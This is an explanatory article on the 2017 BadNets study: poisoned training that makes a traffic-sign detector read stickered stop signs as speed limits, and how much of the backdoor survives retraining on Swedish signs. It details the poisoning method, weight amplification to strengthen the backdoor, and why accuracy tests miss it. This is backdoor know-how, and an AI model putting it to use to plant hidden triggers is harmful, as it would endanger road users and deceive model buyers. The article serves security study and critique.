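# The stop-sign sticker backdoor in traffic-sign detectors and its survival through transfer learning

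## What is a backdoor in a traffic-sign detector?

A backdoor in a neural network is a behaviour that someone has trained into the network and that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. In traffic-sign recognition, the standard example of a trigger is a yellow sticker, about the size of a Post-it note, on a stop sign. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) call any network trained to contain a backdoor a "BadNet". In *BadNets*, they trained a sign detector that recognised ordinary stop signs about as well as a clean detector did, but classified most stop signs with the sticker as speed-limit signs. In a second experiment, they retrained a backdoored US detector on Swedish signs, and the sticker then lowered accuracy in general rather than causing one chosen error.

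The paper went up on the preprint server arXiv in August 2017. A four-page version followed at a workshop of that year's NIPS conference (now NeurIPS), where it was the subject of Garg's 2017 talk, *BadNets*, and won the prize for best attack paper, according to NYU's *Best attack paper award at NIPS ML'Sec17*. The journal version, *BadNets* by Gu, Liu and colleagues, came out in IEEE Access in 2019 and added Kang Liu as an author. It extends the security review of places where people download models, but its traffic-sign tables contain the same numbers as the 2017 ones, so it reports the same two experiments and is not a replication.

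### Classifiers and detectors

A classifier takes an image and returns one label, which works for road signs only if someone has already cropped the sign out of the scene. A car's camera captures a whole street with a small stop sign somewhere in it, so the software has to find the sign before it can label it. A detector does both. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) describe it as a system that picks out the boxes worth labelling and then labels each one, with "background" among the possible labels (*Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*).

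So the last stage of a detector is a classifier, but it has to work with badly cropped pictures, because the boxes rarely fit the object exactly and include some of the surroundings. *Fast R-CNN* (2015), which describes a forerunner of the detector used in New York, attributes the extra difficulty of detection to localisation, which requires processing many candidate locations in every image. Scoring is harder too. A common rule counts a detection as correct only if the label is right and the area shared by the predicted and true boxes is at least half of the area they cover together.

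### One road image through Faster R-CNN

The New York group used Faster R-CNN, a detector that Ren, He and colleagues (2015) had introduced two years earlier. Suppose a frame from a car's camera shows a junction with a stop sign.

The network first passes the frame through five convolutional layers. Each layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across its input and records how strongly each filter responds at each position. Early filters tend to respond to edges and patches of colour, and later ones to more complex shapes. The fifth layer produces a coarse map of the scene, typically with about 2,400 positions, each holding 256 numbers that describe what lies around it.

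A second, smaller network runs over this map and proposes boxes. At each position it starts from nine reference boxes, in three sizes and three proportions. For each box it computes how likely the box is to contain an object, and four numbers that shift and stretch the box to fit. This gives about 21,600 candidates for one image. The detector discards most of them immediately, and Ren and colleagues got good accuracy from only 300 proposals per image. At this stage the stop sign and various other things in the street have boxes around them, but none of the boxes has a class yet.

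For each remaining box, the detector takes the matching patch of the feature map, reduces it to a 6-by-6 grid and passes the resulting 9,216 numbers to the fully connected layers, where every unit is connected to every unit in the previous layer. The first two of these layers have 4,096 units each. The third, the output layer, gives a probability for each class (in the US experiment, a stop sign, a speed-limit sign, a warning sign or no sign) and a final correction to the box.

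The fully connected layers receive the output of the convolutional layers, not the pixels, so a sticker can affect the final label only through that output. This matters in transfer learning, when someone keeps the convolutional layers and replaces the rest.

### Trigger, poisoned data, backdoor

Gu and colleagues define a backdoored network by comparison with an honestly trained one. It must be accurate on ordinary images, but on images that contain the trigger it must give a different label from the honest network's. In a single-target attack, the attacker picks that label, for example by making the network classify stop signs with the trigger as speed-limit signs. In a random-target attack, the attacker trains the network on randomly chosen wrong labels, aiming only to lower its accuracy when the trigger is present.

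Almost anything visible can serve as a trigger. However, it has to be rare in normal use, according to the taxonomy of machine learning attacks from NIST (2025), the US standards institute. A common trigger would keep setting off the backdoor, and users would notice.

The simplest design for a backdoored network would put two networks side by side, one to classify the sign and one to check for the sticker, with a final layer that overrides the first when the second detects the sticker. This fails in the 2017 paper's scenario because the customer specifies the architecture and would notice the extra parts. The attacker therefore has to fit both jobs into the weights of one ordinary network, and does so by poisoning the training data. The attacker copies some of the training images, pastes the trigger onto the sign in each copy, changes the label and trains on the mixture. Training adjusts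 the weights to fit all the examples and has no way to distinguish false labels from true ones. NIST credits the 2017 paper with the first backdoor attack of this kind, and mentions a second group working on the same idea at the time.

### Measuring a backdoor

Clean accuracy is a network's accuracy on images without the trigger, and the attacker wants it to stay where it was. The attack success rate describes what happens when the trigger is present. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, a follow-up from the same laboratory, define it in two ways:

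- For a single-target attack it is the share of triggered inputs that the network assigns to the chosen class. If 90 out of 100 stop signs with stickers come out as speed-limit signs, the rate is 90%.
- For a random-target attack it is 1 minus triggered accuracy divided by clean accuracy. If a detector names 80% of clean signs correctly and 20% of those with stickers, the rate is 1 − 0.20/0.80, or 75%.

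The second formula can overstate an attack's success, because a sticker hides part of the sign and can lower accuracy even without a backdoor. When Gu and colleagues put the yellow square on the test signs, the accuracy of their backdoor-free US detector fell from 90.0% to 82.0%. The formula would count this drop as an attack success of about 9%. Any figure for a random-target attack should therefore be reported with the accuracy loss that the sticker causes in a backdoor-free network.

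The success of a backdoor in a detector can also be measured in different ways. *AnywhereDoor* (2025) measures the share of manipulated boxes that show the intended behaviour. *BadDet+* (2026) puts the trigger on one object at a time and also measures the true detection rate, because a detector may put a speed-limit box on a sign and still keep the stop-sign box. A car's software could well treat that case differently from one where the stop-sign box is missing. The 2017 tables give a single accuracy figure per class and do not separate the two cases.

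### Who trains the network, and who checks it

Training a large image network in 2017 could take weeks on many processors, so many people preferred to use a network someone else had trained. *BadNets* describes two hypothetical victims.

In one scenario, a customer outsources the training. She sends a provider her training images and a description of the network (the number and size of its layers and the functions that connect them), and gets back a set of weights. The provider is the attacker and controls the whole training process. He can add images, falsify labels, change the learning rate or even set weights by hand, but he cannot alter the architecture or see the images that the customer has held back for testing. She runs the returned network on those images and accepts it if its accuracy reaches a threshold, which she might take from experience, from a simpler model of her own or from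 the contract.

The other victim is a developer who downloads a network trained for one task and adapts it to another, which is called transfer learning. The developer can continue training all the weights from their current values, which is one form of fine-tuning, or can freeze most layers, leaving their weights unchanged, and retrain only the last few. Freezing is popular in image work because the convolutional layers detect shapes that are useful for many tasks, and it saves most of the computation. In the Swedish experiment, the hypothetical developer froze all the convolutional layers and retrained the three fully connected layers from scratch.

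In the transfer-learning attack, the attacker controls all of the initial training and the file the developer downloads, but has no influence over the retraining or its data. The developer can test the downloaded network on public images for its original task, then test the retrained network on her own images for the new task. The backdoor succeeds only if the network passes both tests and the trigger still affects its output in the new task. Gu and colleagues call this the harder attack, and treat outsourcing as the special case in which the task stays the same and there is no retraining.

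Both victims have all of the network's weights, so they could examine its internals. BadNets assumes that they check only its accuracy, which is common practice.

### Why a test on clean images misses it

Accuracy on a held-out set is an average over its images. If a fraction ε of them carries the trigger, the backdoor's response to the trigger can change that average by at most ε. In ordinary road photographs, no sign has the attacker's yellow square on it, so ε is zero and the score doesn't measure how the network would respond to one. Adding more photographs of the same kind doesn't help. Poisoned training may still reduce clean accuracy somewhat, and a large drop would reveal the attack, so the attacker's first aim is to keep clean accuracy high. Cruder poisoning damages a model on all its inputs, and according to NIST, ordinary performance figures usually expose it.

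*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with a bank that buys a loan classifier. The bank can confirm that the classifier is accurate on a sample of typical customers, but this doesn't show how it handles rare inputs. A dishonest supplier could charge applicants to learn which small change to the requested amount guarantees approval.

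The same paper proves a much stronger result under standard cryptographic assumptions. A supplier can use digital signatures to put a backdoor into any classifier so that no efficient procedure limited to feeding it inputs will find an input on which the original and altered versions disagree. The proof does not cover the 2017 sticker backdoor, which escapes an accuracy test, a weaker property than being undetectable. Goldwasser and colleagues think that backdoors made by data poisoning probably fail their stricter standard, which requires that a backdoor stay undetectable even to an examiner who has the network's weights.

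### Stickers that need no backdoor

In July 2017, a month before *BadNets* appeared, *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) also used stickers to make sign classifiers mistake stop signs for speed-limit signs, but without altering their training. The algorithm searches for a change to the sign, confined to a few sticker-shaped areas, that pushes a trained classifier towards the wrong label across many photographs taken from different distances and angles. It also penalises large changes and colours that a printer cannot reproduce. One classifier labelled a real stop sign with black and white stickers as "Speed Limit 45" in 100% of the stationary test images and 84.8% of the frames filmed from a moving car.

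Such a pattern is an adversarial example, an input adjusted to exploit errors that a network makes even when it hasn't been tampered with. The attacker needs the network's architecture and weights, or a close copy of them, and the stickers' appearance depends largely on the network. The stickers may also not work on a different system. The classifiers in that work received signs that the experimenters had cropped out of the picture. When Lu and colleagues ran two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the group's images and videos, both found the altered stop signs about as well as real ones.

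In December, however, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) reported new stickers in *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers*. This time they computed the stickers against YOLO, which then mislabeled or missed the sign much of the time. The same stickers also fooled Faster R-CNN in many video frames. The group had to simulate a wider range of viewing conditions than an attack on a classifier had required, probably because a detector also uses the sign's surroundings.

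To plant a backdoor, an attacker must corrupt the network's training before the network is used, which makers of adversarial stickers never have to do. But he can choose the sticker freely, and it can be inconspicuous. Gu and colleagues used a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, and the attack succeeded with each. Once the network is in use, the attacker has nothing left to compute and can use an ordinary Post-it note. Gu and colleagues also expected backdoors to remain a threat even if someone found a way to prevent adversarial examples, because recognising a particular feature and treating it specially is part of what a network normally does.

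## How did a sticker turn a stop sign into a speed limit?

Gu and colleagues tried their method on handwritten digits before they applied it to road signs. They used MNIST, a task in which a network sorts small grey images of digits into ten classes, and their network trained on clean data got 99.5% of them right. Their trigger was either one bright pixel or a small pattern of bright pixels in the bottom right corner, which they had checked was dark in all the original images. In one series of runs, they poisoned the training set to make the network read one chosen digit as another, and they tried all 90 pairs. The attack was least reliable for 1s relabelled as 5s, where it failed on only 0.09% of the images with the trigger. Gu and colleagues report in the 2019 journal version that the 90 networks had error rates between 0.45% and 0.67% on clean images, compared with 0.5% for the network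 trained on clean data.

The attack on digit images still worked when only 10% of the training set was poisoned. At 33% and 50% it became more reliable but caused more errors on clean images, with both changes under a percentage point. Digits are an easy case because the trigger always has the same size and position and sits on a black background. A trigger on a road sign can appear anywhere in the frame, at any size and from various angles.

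### The road images

For the road experiment, Gu and colleagues used 8,612 images of US traffic signs from the LISA dataset, which a laboratory at the University of California, San Diego compiled from car-mounted cameras. Each image has a box round every sign and a label for its type. The dataset distinguishes dozens of sign types, but the detector had to learn only three classes: stop signs, speed-limit signs (whatever the limit) and warning signs.

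Gu and colleagues used 8,612 images, but *Traffic Sign Detection for U.S. Roads* (Møgelmose, Liu and Trivedi, 2014), which they cite for the data, lists only 8,055, with 6,610 in the original set and 1,445 in an extension. Gu and colleagues do not account for the other 557. In 2018, Liu and colleagues, from Gu's laboratory, split the data into 6,889 images for training and 1,724 for testing, so the 2017 test set probably had about 1,700 images.

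Many of the signs in the images are tiny. UCSD's page on the original set, *LISA Traffic Sign Dataset*, gives sizes from 6 by 6 pixels to 167 by 168. A Post-it note is about a tenth as wide as an ordinary US stop sign, so at true scale it would be two pixels wide on a sign 20 pixels across and would disappear on the smallest signs.

Møgelmose and colleagues count only 3,156 of the original set's 7,855 signs in colour images; the rest are in grey ones. Gu and colleagues do not say what they did with the grey images. If they pasted a bright yellow square onto a grey photograph, the sticker would be the only coloured thing in it, and a network could learn to spot it more easily than on a real street.

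The images are video frames, so the same physical sign can appear many times. In one set of test sequences, Møgelmose and colleagues counted 77 stop signs and 682 detections of them, or about nine per sign. If frames of the same sign ended up in both the training and test images, the test was easier than detecting unfamiliar signs on the road. The New York group does not say whether it kept all frames of a sign in the same set. Any overlap would have helped both the clean and the backdoored detectors, so it affects their absolute accuracies more than the comparison between them.

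Speed-limit signs were already known to be difficult to detect. Møgelmose and colleagues used an older kind of detector that found 93.6% of stop signs and 89.2% of warning signs, but only 47.7% of speed-limit signs. They attributed this to the American speed-limit sign's lack of a distinctive shape or a colour that stands out. Faster R-CNN performed much better, but its performance still fell most on speed-limit signs when Gu and colleagues tampered with the training or covered part of the sign.

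### Pasting stickers and changing labels

Gu and colleagues pasted the trigger (the yellow square, the bomb or the flower) at the bottom of the sign. The box around the sign gave its position and size, so they could scale the sticker to match. The data did not include the camera's angle to the sign, so they could not tilt the sticker. On a sign seen from the side, the sticker therefore faced the camera more directly than a real one would.

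For the single-target attack, the researchers labelled every stop sign that had a sticker as a speed limit sign. For the random-target attack, they put the sticker on signs of all three classes and gave each one a wrong label chosen at random. They trained a detector for each attack with each of three stickers, which produced six backdoored detectors with the same architecture as the clean one.

Suppose the training set contains a picture of a stop sign and a poisoned copy of it. The two pictures differ only in a small yellow patch, but the original is labeled "stop" and the copy "speed limit". Both show the same red paint, eight corners and word STOP, so the network can get both right only if the patch changes its answer. Over thousands of training steps, the weights shift until the patch outweighs the sign's other features. Genuine speed-limit signs remain in the data with their proper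 labels, so the class "speed limit" ends up covering both white rectangles and red octagons with a sticker.

Gu and colleagues do not say what share of their road images they poisoned. When Liu and colleagues rebuilt the random-target attack in 2018, they added a poisoned copy of every training image, so half of the resulting training set was poisoned. The 10% that sufficed for digits may therefore not be enough for road signs. Needing more poisoned images would be a serious obstacle for an attacker who could only slip a few pictures into someone else's dataset, but not for one who runs the whole training, as in the outsourcing scenario.

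The attacker does not have to train a detector from scratch. In the instructions for their code, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg start with a network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and continue training it on the poisoned road signs.

### The single-target result

Gu and colleagues tested each detector on ordinary images and then on stop signs with the sticker it had learned. The first four rows show the percentage of signs that the detector labelled correctly, and the last row shows the percentage that it labelled as the attacker wanted.

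| Test images | Honest detector | Yellow-square backdoor | Bomb backdoor | Flower backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop signs, no sticker | 89.7 | 87.8 | 88.4 | 89.9 |
| Speed-limit signs, no sticker | 88.3 | 82.9 | 76.3 | 84.7 |
| Warning signs, no sticker | 91.0 | 93.3 | 91.4 | 93.1 |
| Average, no sticker | 90.0 | 89.3 | 87.1 | 90.2 |
| Stop signs with sticker, read as speed limit | not given | 90.3 | 94.2 | 93.7 |

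Each of the three stickers made the detector misread a stop sign as a speed limit more than 90% of the time. Each backdoored detector made this mistake more reliably than it recognised real speed-limit signs. With the bomb sticker, the rates were 94.2% and 76.3%. One likely reason is that the pasted copies of each sticker came from the same image file and varied only in size, while real signs vary with light, dirt, distance and angle. The test stickers were also pasted copies, so the yellow square's 90.3% success rate is for a digital image, and a paper square outdoors could do worse.

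The table doesn't show how often the honest detector reads stickered stop signs as speed limits, so it leaves open whether a sticker would cause this error in any detector. Gu and colleagues reported that figure when they released their code, using a slightly different implementation and a different division of the images. The honest detector read fewer than 1.5% of stickered stop signs as speed limits, while the backdoored detectors did so for 90.9% of signs with the yellow square, 91.9% with the bomb and 92.1% with the flower. The poisoned training therefore caused the error, and the attack's results were almost the same as in the table.

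American warning signs are yellow diamonds, so a detector that treated any patch of yellow as the trigger would have done badly on them. The yellow-square detector named 93.3% of ordinary warning signs correctly. It is less clear how precise the trigger was, because Gu and colleagues do not report results for a sticker of another colour, a yellow square elsewhere on the sign, or a warning sign with the sticker on it.

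They also do not define accuracy for a detector, which can miss a sign as well as mislabel it. The detector may have labeled the remaining 9.7% of stickered stop signs as stop signs or warning signs, or missed them.

### Did ordinary accuracy fall by less than 1%?

Gu and colleagues write in their introduction that the backdoored network lost less than 1% of its accuracy on clean images, giving the yellow note as the example. They repeat the claim in the journal version. It is true for the yellow square, where average accuracy fell from 90.0% to 89.3%, and for the flower, where it rose slightly. For the bomb, average accuracy fell by 2.9 percentage points.

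Accuracy changed more for some types of sign than it did on average. On speed-limit signs, it fell by 5.4 points with the yellow square, 3.6 with the flower and 12 with the bomb. If the test set was as large as Liu and colleagues report, it contained roughly 400 speed-limit signs, and the detector backdoored with the bomb sticker got nearly 50 more of them wrong than the clean detector did. Accuracy on warning signs rose with every sticker.

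Warning signs also count for more than the other two classes in the table's averages. The averages are consistent with a test set of about 30% stop signs, 23% speed-limit signs and 47% warning signs, so a gain on warning signs offsets a loss about twice as large on speed-limit signs. If the three classes had counted equally, the average would have fallen by 1.7 points with the yellow square and 4.3 with the bomb.

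The poisoning may not have caused the losses on speed-limit signs, even though the false examples went into that class. In the later run, the honest detector of Gu and colleagues recognised only 83.3% of speed-limit signs, five points fewer than in the paper, and the bomb detector recognised 84.1%, so the 12-point loss had disappeared. But the yellow-square detector did worse than the honest one in every class, by 2.3 points on stop signs, 1.2 on speed-limit signs and 1.3 on warning signs. Its average loss is therefore more than 1% whatever the mix of signs.

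Each of these figures comes from a single trained network, and two training runs can differ by a few points even without a backdoor. The experiments are too small to establish a drop of "less than 1%", but they support the looser claim that poisoning lowers accuracy by a few points at most on average.

That is still good enough for an attacker, because the customer in the outsourcing scenario paid someone else to do the training and has no clean detector to compare with. If she asked for an average accuracy of 85%, she would accept all three backdoored detectors. If she asked for 80% in every class, she would reject the detector with the bomb-sticker backdoor from the 2017 paper, but she would have no reason to suspect a backdoor. She would probably think the provider had done a poor job on speed-limit signs.

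### Random wrong labels

Gu and colleagues trained three random-target detectors but reported results only for the one with the yellow square. This time they also tested the detector without a backdoor on signs with the sticker.

| Detector and test images | Stop signs | Speed-limit signs | Warning signs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, no sticker | 87.8 | 88.3 | 91.0 | 90.0 |
| Honest, with sticker | 81.3 | 72.6 | 87.2 | 82.0 |
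| Backdoored, no sticker | 87.8 | 83.2 | 87.1 | 86.4 |
| Backdoored, with sticker | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.9 | 1.3 |

The sticker reduced the backdoored detector's accuracy from 86.4% to 1.3%. Covering part of each sign lowered the clean detector's accuracy by just eight points overall, with a drop of 15.7 points on speed-limit signs and only 3.8 on warning signs. This fits Møgelmose and colleagues' finding that a plain white rectangle gives a detector little to recognize, so a yellow patch on it does more harm.

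If the sticker had merely confused the detector into guessing at random among the three classes, the detector's accuracy would have been about 33%, far above the actual 1.3%. A network that is wrong on nearly every sign of every class must either miss the signs or recognise each one and then give a different answer. The second is more likely, because every poisoned training example had a sign label and none was labelled "background". The digit experiment included a similar case, in which the trigger made the network add one to each digit. It could do that reliably only if it had first identified the correct digit.

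Gu and colleagues state that the detector assigned more than 98% of the stickered signs to one of the other two classes. That is true only if it missed almost none of them, which can't be determined from the accuracy figure alone because a sign with the wrong label and a sign with no box would affect it equally.

This backdoor also reduced accuracy on ordinary images more than the single-target one with the same sticker. Average accuracy without the sticker was 3.6 points below the clean detector's, which the paper calls only marginally lower. Accuracy fell 5.1 points on speed-limit signs and 3.9 on warning signs. This attack was more demanding because the sticker had to change the network's answer for three classes instead of one.

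The honest detector recognises 87.8% of clean stop signs in this table but 89.7% in the earlier one, although its other clean figures are identical in both. The higher figure is more likely to be right. With the proportions of signs worked out above, it gives the printed overall accuracy of 90.0%, while 87.8% would give 89.4%. Someone probably copied 87.8% from the backdoored detector's figures by mistake. Gu and colleagues printed both numbers again in 2019. The main result is the same either way, but the sticker lowered the honest detector's accuracy on stop signs by 8.4 points if the higher figure is correct and by 6.5 if the lower one is.

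### A real Post-it note

The stickers described so far existed only in image files. To test the attack on a real sign, Gu and colleagues stuck a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The backdoored detector labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

The picture became the best-known part of the work. A press report reproduced in NYU's *Even Artificial Neural Networks Can Have Exploitable ‘Backdoors’* (2017) uses "Garg's Post-it" as its example of the secret signal that triggers a backdoor. In the journal version, Gu and colleagues call the test the first physical demonstration of a backdoor attack on traffic-sign detection.

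The photograph shows that a real paper note triggered the backdoor at least once. This had been in doubt because the detector learned from flat, evenly coloured squares pasted into its training images without regard to the sign's angle. It might have learned to detect some quirk of the pasting, such as an unnaturally sharp edge. A paper note has a shadow and a texture, and its colour in a photograph varies with the light.

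A single photograph is weak evidence of how often the note would work. If it worked in only one photograph out of ten, there would still have been a 10% chance of getting this result from one picture. A footnote in the paper mentions "photographs", but the text gives the output for only one, so readers cannot tell whether the note worked in the others. The 95% is the probability that the detector assigned to the speed-limit class in this image. It doesn't measure how often the note works, because a network's answer and confidence can both change from one frame to the next.

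Gu and colleagues also don't report testing the same sign without the note or running the same photograph through the honestly trained detector, though both comparisons would have been easy. Given the results on pasted stickers, that detector would be unlikely to call the sign a speed limit, so these omissions matter less than the lack of repetition. *CIS-BA* (2025), which describes a later backdoor attack on detectors, used video with different lighting, distances and viewing angles, and counted how often the backdoor went off without its trigger.

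A moving car would see the sign in many frames, first from far away, when the Post-it might cover a pixel or less. Software can also combine the frames. Møgelmose and colleagues built a system that announced a sign only after three consecutive detections, which removed almost all of its false alarms. To fool a system like that, the Post-it would have to work several times in a row, and the New York group didn't test this.

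### Neurons that respond to the sticker

In the digit experiment, Gu and colleagues plotted the filters in the network's first layer as small images, and some appeared to respond only to the backdoor's bright pixels in the corner. They found no such filters in the road-sign detectors. They think this is because the signs, and so the stickers, appear at many sizes and angles, which no single small filter could match. The network may instead recognize the sticker over several layers, much as it does the signs themselves.

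Gu and colleagues ran the random-target detector on clean images and on images with the sticker, averaged the activity of each neuron in the fifth and last convolutional layer over each set, and subtracted one average from the other. Three distinct groups of neurons stood out. According to the researchers, these neurons were active if and only if the sticker was present, and the sticker did not affect the other neurons.

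"If and only if" is stronger than the evidence, because the plots show averages. A neuron with a high average on stickered images may still not activate on some of them, and one with a low average on clean images may occasionally activate. The comparison also doesn't include a detector without the backdoor. Any network that has learned to find yellow warning signs might have neurons that respond to a yellow patch but don't change a stop sign's label. The plots alone don't establish that these neurons cause the wrong answer.

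Other work from the same laboratory makes a causal role more likely. Liu and colleagues rebuilt the random-target detector and removed the neurons in the same layer that were least active on clean images, stopping once accuracy on clean signs had dropped by more than 4%. By then the attack success rate had fallen from 98% to 35%, so neurons that are mostly inactive on ordinary road scenes carried a large part of the backdoor. The sticker would have a success rate of only about 9% on a detector without the backdoor, so some of the backdoor must have remained in neurons that the detector also uses to recognise ordinary signs.

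## What survived retraining on Swedish signs?

After retraining on Swedish signs, the backdoored detector recognised fewer signs when they had the sticker on them, but the loss of accuracy was far smaller than in the US detector. Gu and colleagues report no case in which the retrained detector mistook a stop sign for a speed-limit sign. Short accounts of their 2017 work tend to confuse its two road-sign experiments and conclude that the stop-sign attack survived retraining for another country, which the Swedish experiment did not show.

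The paper's abstract makes it easy to assume that the specific stop-sign error survived retraining. It describes that error and then adds, in the same sentence, that "the backdoor in our US street sign detector can persist" through retraining. In his October 2017 blog summary of the paper, Adrian Colyer pointed out that the retraining test measured only whether the sticker confused the network, not whether it produced a class the attacker had chosen.

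### From three classes to five

Gu and colleagues first acted as the attacker, training a US detector on clean and poisoned images. They then acted as a developer who had downloaded it. They kept its convolutional layers, widened the output layer from three sign classes to five, and retrained all three fully connected layers from scratch on Swedish images with no stickers or false labels.

Retraining the three fully connected layers from scratch erased everything they had learned from US signs, including any link between the sticker and a wrong answer. It also replaced about 55 million of the detector's 59 million weights, going by the layer sizes in the paper. The five convolutional layers hold 3.7 million weights, and the part that proposes boxes, which is also convolutional, holds another 0.6 million. The paper does not mention retraining that part, so it presumably kept proposing boxes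 as it had learned to for US signs.

As a control, the researchers took a US detector trained without the backdoor and retrained it in the same way. They set no threshold for how much the sticker had to lower accuracy for the attack to count as a success.

Freezing all the convolutional layers was realistic for 2017. In the journal version, Gu and colleagues cite several popular tutorials that recommend it and a Chinese traffic-sign detector whose developers did this with a pre-trained network.

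### The Swedish photographs

The new images came from CVL's *Traffic Signs Dataset* (2011), which the Computer Vision Laboratory at Linköping University recorded with a colour camera on a car's dashboard. The laboratory drove more than 350 km of highways and city roads, collected over 20,000 frames and labelled every fifth one by hand. The labelled frames contain 3,488 signs. At a distance of 30 metres, a 90 cm wide motorway speed sign is about 50 pixels wide in the image, so a Post-it note on it would be about four pixels wide at true scale.

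The labelled images come in two sets of roughly 2,000 each, and CVL asks users to train on one and test on the other. Gu and colleagues do not give their split. If they followed that instruction, the developer retrained on less than a third as many images as Liu and colleagues list for training the US detector.

Gu and colleagues sorted the Swedish signs into five classes: information, mandatory, prohibitory, warning and other. None of these is "stop" or "speed limit". A 50 km/h sign would normally count as prohibitory, along with no-parking signs and many others. CVL's list of sign types has no stop sign, but the list can't be complete, because it has no warning signs either. Any stop signs in the test images probably fell under "other", and the paper gives no separate result for them. The retrained network therefore could not label a stop sign as a speed limit, the error that made the US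 experiment famous.

### Accuracy with and without the sticker

The table gives the percentage of Swedish signs that each network labelled correctly. The last column shows how much more the sticker lowered the backdoored network's accuracy than the control's, in percentage points.

| Class | Control, no sticker | Control, with sticker | Backdoored, no sticker | Backdoored, with sticker | Extra loss |
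|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 69.5 | 71.9 | 74.0 | 62.4 | 14.0 |
| Mandatory | 55.3 | 50.5 | 69.0 | 46.7 | 17.5 |
| Prohibitory | 89.7 | 85.4 | 85.8 | 77.5 | 4.0 |
| Warning | 68.1 | 50.8 | 63.5 | 40.9 | 5.3 |
| Other | 59.3 | 56.9 | 61.4 | 44.2 | 14.8 |
| Average | 72.7 | 70.2 | 74.9 | 61.6 | 10.8 |

On average, the sticker cut the backdoored network's accuracy on Swedish signs from 74.9% to 61.6%, a loss of 13.3 points. It cut the control's from 72.7% to 70.2%, a loss of 2.5 points unrelated to any backdoor. The 10.8-point difference between these losses is the best single estimate of the backdoor's remaining effect after retraining.

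The US detector with the random-target backdoor had labelled almost no stickered signs correctly. By the measure for random-target attacks, the success rate was about 98.5% in that detector (1 − 1.3/86.4) and about 18% in the Swedish network (1 − 61.6/74.9). The sticker alone would produce a score of about 3% on the Swedish control. Beyond the loss that the sticker causes in an honest network, the backdoor lowered accuracy by 77 points on US signs and 11 on Swedish ones, so about a seventh of its effect remained.

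The developer would have had no reason to complain about her network's accuracy on clean signs, which was 2.2 points higher than that of a network built from a detector without the backdoor. Both networks scored well below the 90% that the US detector without the backdoor reached on US signs, but the Swedish data are difficult. CVL reports that an earlier method, which compared the outlines of signs, found 95% of one type of lane sign but only 47% of give-way signs.

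Gu and colleagues note that the control shows no drop similar to the backdoored network's, which is true on average and for most classes but not for warning signs. The control lost 17.3 points on them and the backdoored network lost 22.6, so the sticker would have caused most of that drop even without the backdoor. The US detector trained without the backdoor had lost only 3.8 points on American warning signs, and the paper does not explain why the loss was so much larger on Swedish ones.

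Warning signs hardly affect the average because there were few of them. The printed averages fit a test set with roughly 40% information signs, 30% prohibitory signs and under 10% warning signs, though somewhat different mixtures also fit. If each class counted equally, the control's loss would double to 5.3 points and the backdoored network's would rise to 16.4. The extra loss would then be 11.1 points instead of 10.8, so the main result doesn't depend on the mix of signs.

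The figures for single classes are much less reliable. On clean mandatory signs, the backdoored network beat the control by 13.7 points, but the backdoor is unlikely to be the cause. The random starting weights in the new layers or the differences between the two networks' convolutional layers could shift a small class by that much. Gu and colleagues report only one network of each kind, without repeated runs to show how much the results vary. If they tested on half of the labelled signs, the test set had perhaps 140 warning signs, and the extra loss of 5.3 points on that class comes to about seven signs.

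Mandatory signs, the class with the largest extra loss, show the problem. Their figure in the last column is 17.5 points, but with the sticker on, the backdoored network got 46.7% of them right and the control 50.5%, a gap of only 3.8 points. Most of the 17.5 comes from the backdoored network's high score on clean mandatory signs. Comparing the two networks directly on signs with the sticker gives an average gap of 8.6 points. The backdoored network did worse than the control in all five classes here too, so chance is unlikely to have produced the whole effect.

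As in the US tests, the accuracy figures do not separate mislabelled signs from missed ones.

### Which backdoored detector did they retrain?

The paper does not state explicitly which of the six backdoored US detectors was retrained to make the Swedish network, or which sticker the researchers put on the Swedish signs.

The Swedish network was probably retrained from a random-target detector. Gu and colleagues found the neurons in a random-target detector that respond to the sticker, and looked for those same neurons in the Swedish network. They later amplified these neurons to strengthen the attack. The results without amplification have the same two averages, 74.9% and 61.6%, as the main Swedish result, so both came from the same network. The sticker was probably the yellow square, the only one for which the paper gives random-target results.

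The released code doesn't resolve this question. Gu and colleagues state in the journal version that all the code and data needed to reproduce their results are online. Their instructions for the code explain how to download the US signs and poison them for either attack, but list no Swedish images and no retraining script.

If the group retrained a random-target detector, the detector had never contained the rule for labeling a stop sign as a speed limit, so that rule could not have survived. If the group retrained a single-target detector instead, the developer discarded the layers that chose the "speed limit" label. *Regula Sub-rosa* (2019) showed that an attacker can use a "latent backdoor" to make a chosen error survive this kind of retraining, but the 2017 paper did not attempt this.

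### The neurons in the retrained network

Gu and colleagues averaged the activity of the last convolutional layer over Swedish images with and without the sticker, as they had done for US images. The neurons that had responded to the sticker in the US detector also responded to it in the Swedish images.

This was partly inevitable, because the developer had not changed the convolutional layers, so an identical patch of an image would produce identical activity in both networks. The sticker still excited those neurons on unfamiliar signs, which the unchanged layers alone did not guarantee, but the response was apparently weaker. In the plots in Gu and colleagues' journal version, the colour scale for the difference between stickered and clean images has labels up to 40 for the US network and only up to 15 for the Swedish one. The scales for clean images go up to 50 in both. These scales are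 rough evidence, because a few extreme neurons can set their range, but they suggest that part of the weakening occurred before the signal reached the new layers.

### Turning up the backdoor

An attacker who expects retraining to weaken the backdoor can strengthen it before releasing the network. Gu and colleagues took the three groups of neurons that responded to the sticker and multiplied their input weights by a factor k. They made several versions of the US detector, each with a different k, and retrained each one on Swedish signs as before. They reasoned that if these neurons are active only when the sticker is present, amplifying them should reduce accuracy on signs with the sticker and barely affect accuracy on other signs.

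The table shows each Swedish network's average accuracy in per cent, the gap between the two figures in percentage points, and the success rate calculated from them.

| k | No sticker | With sticker | Gap | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (unaltered) | 74.9 | 61.6 | 13.3 | 18% |
| 10 | 71.3 | 49.7 | 21.6 | 30% |
| 20 | 68.3 | 45.1 | 23.2 | 34% |
| 30 | 65.3 | 40.5 | 24.8 | 38% |
| 50 | 62.4 | 34.3 | 28.1 | 45% |
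| 70 | 60.8 | 32.8 | 28.0 | 46% |
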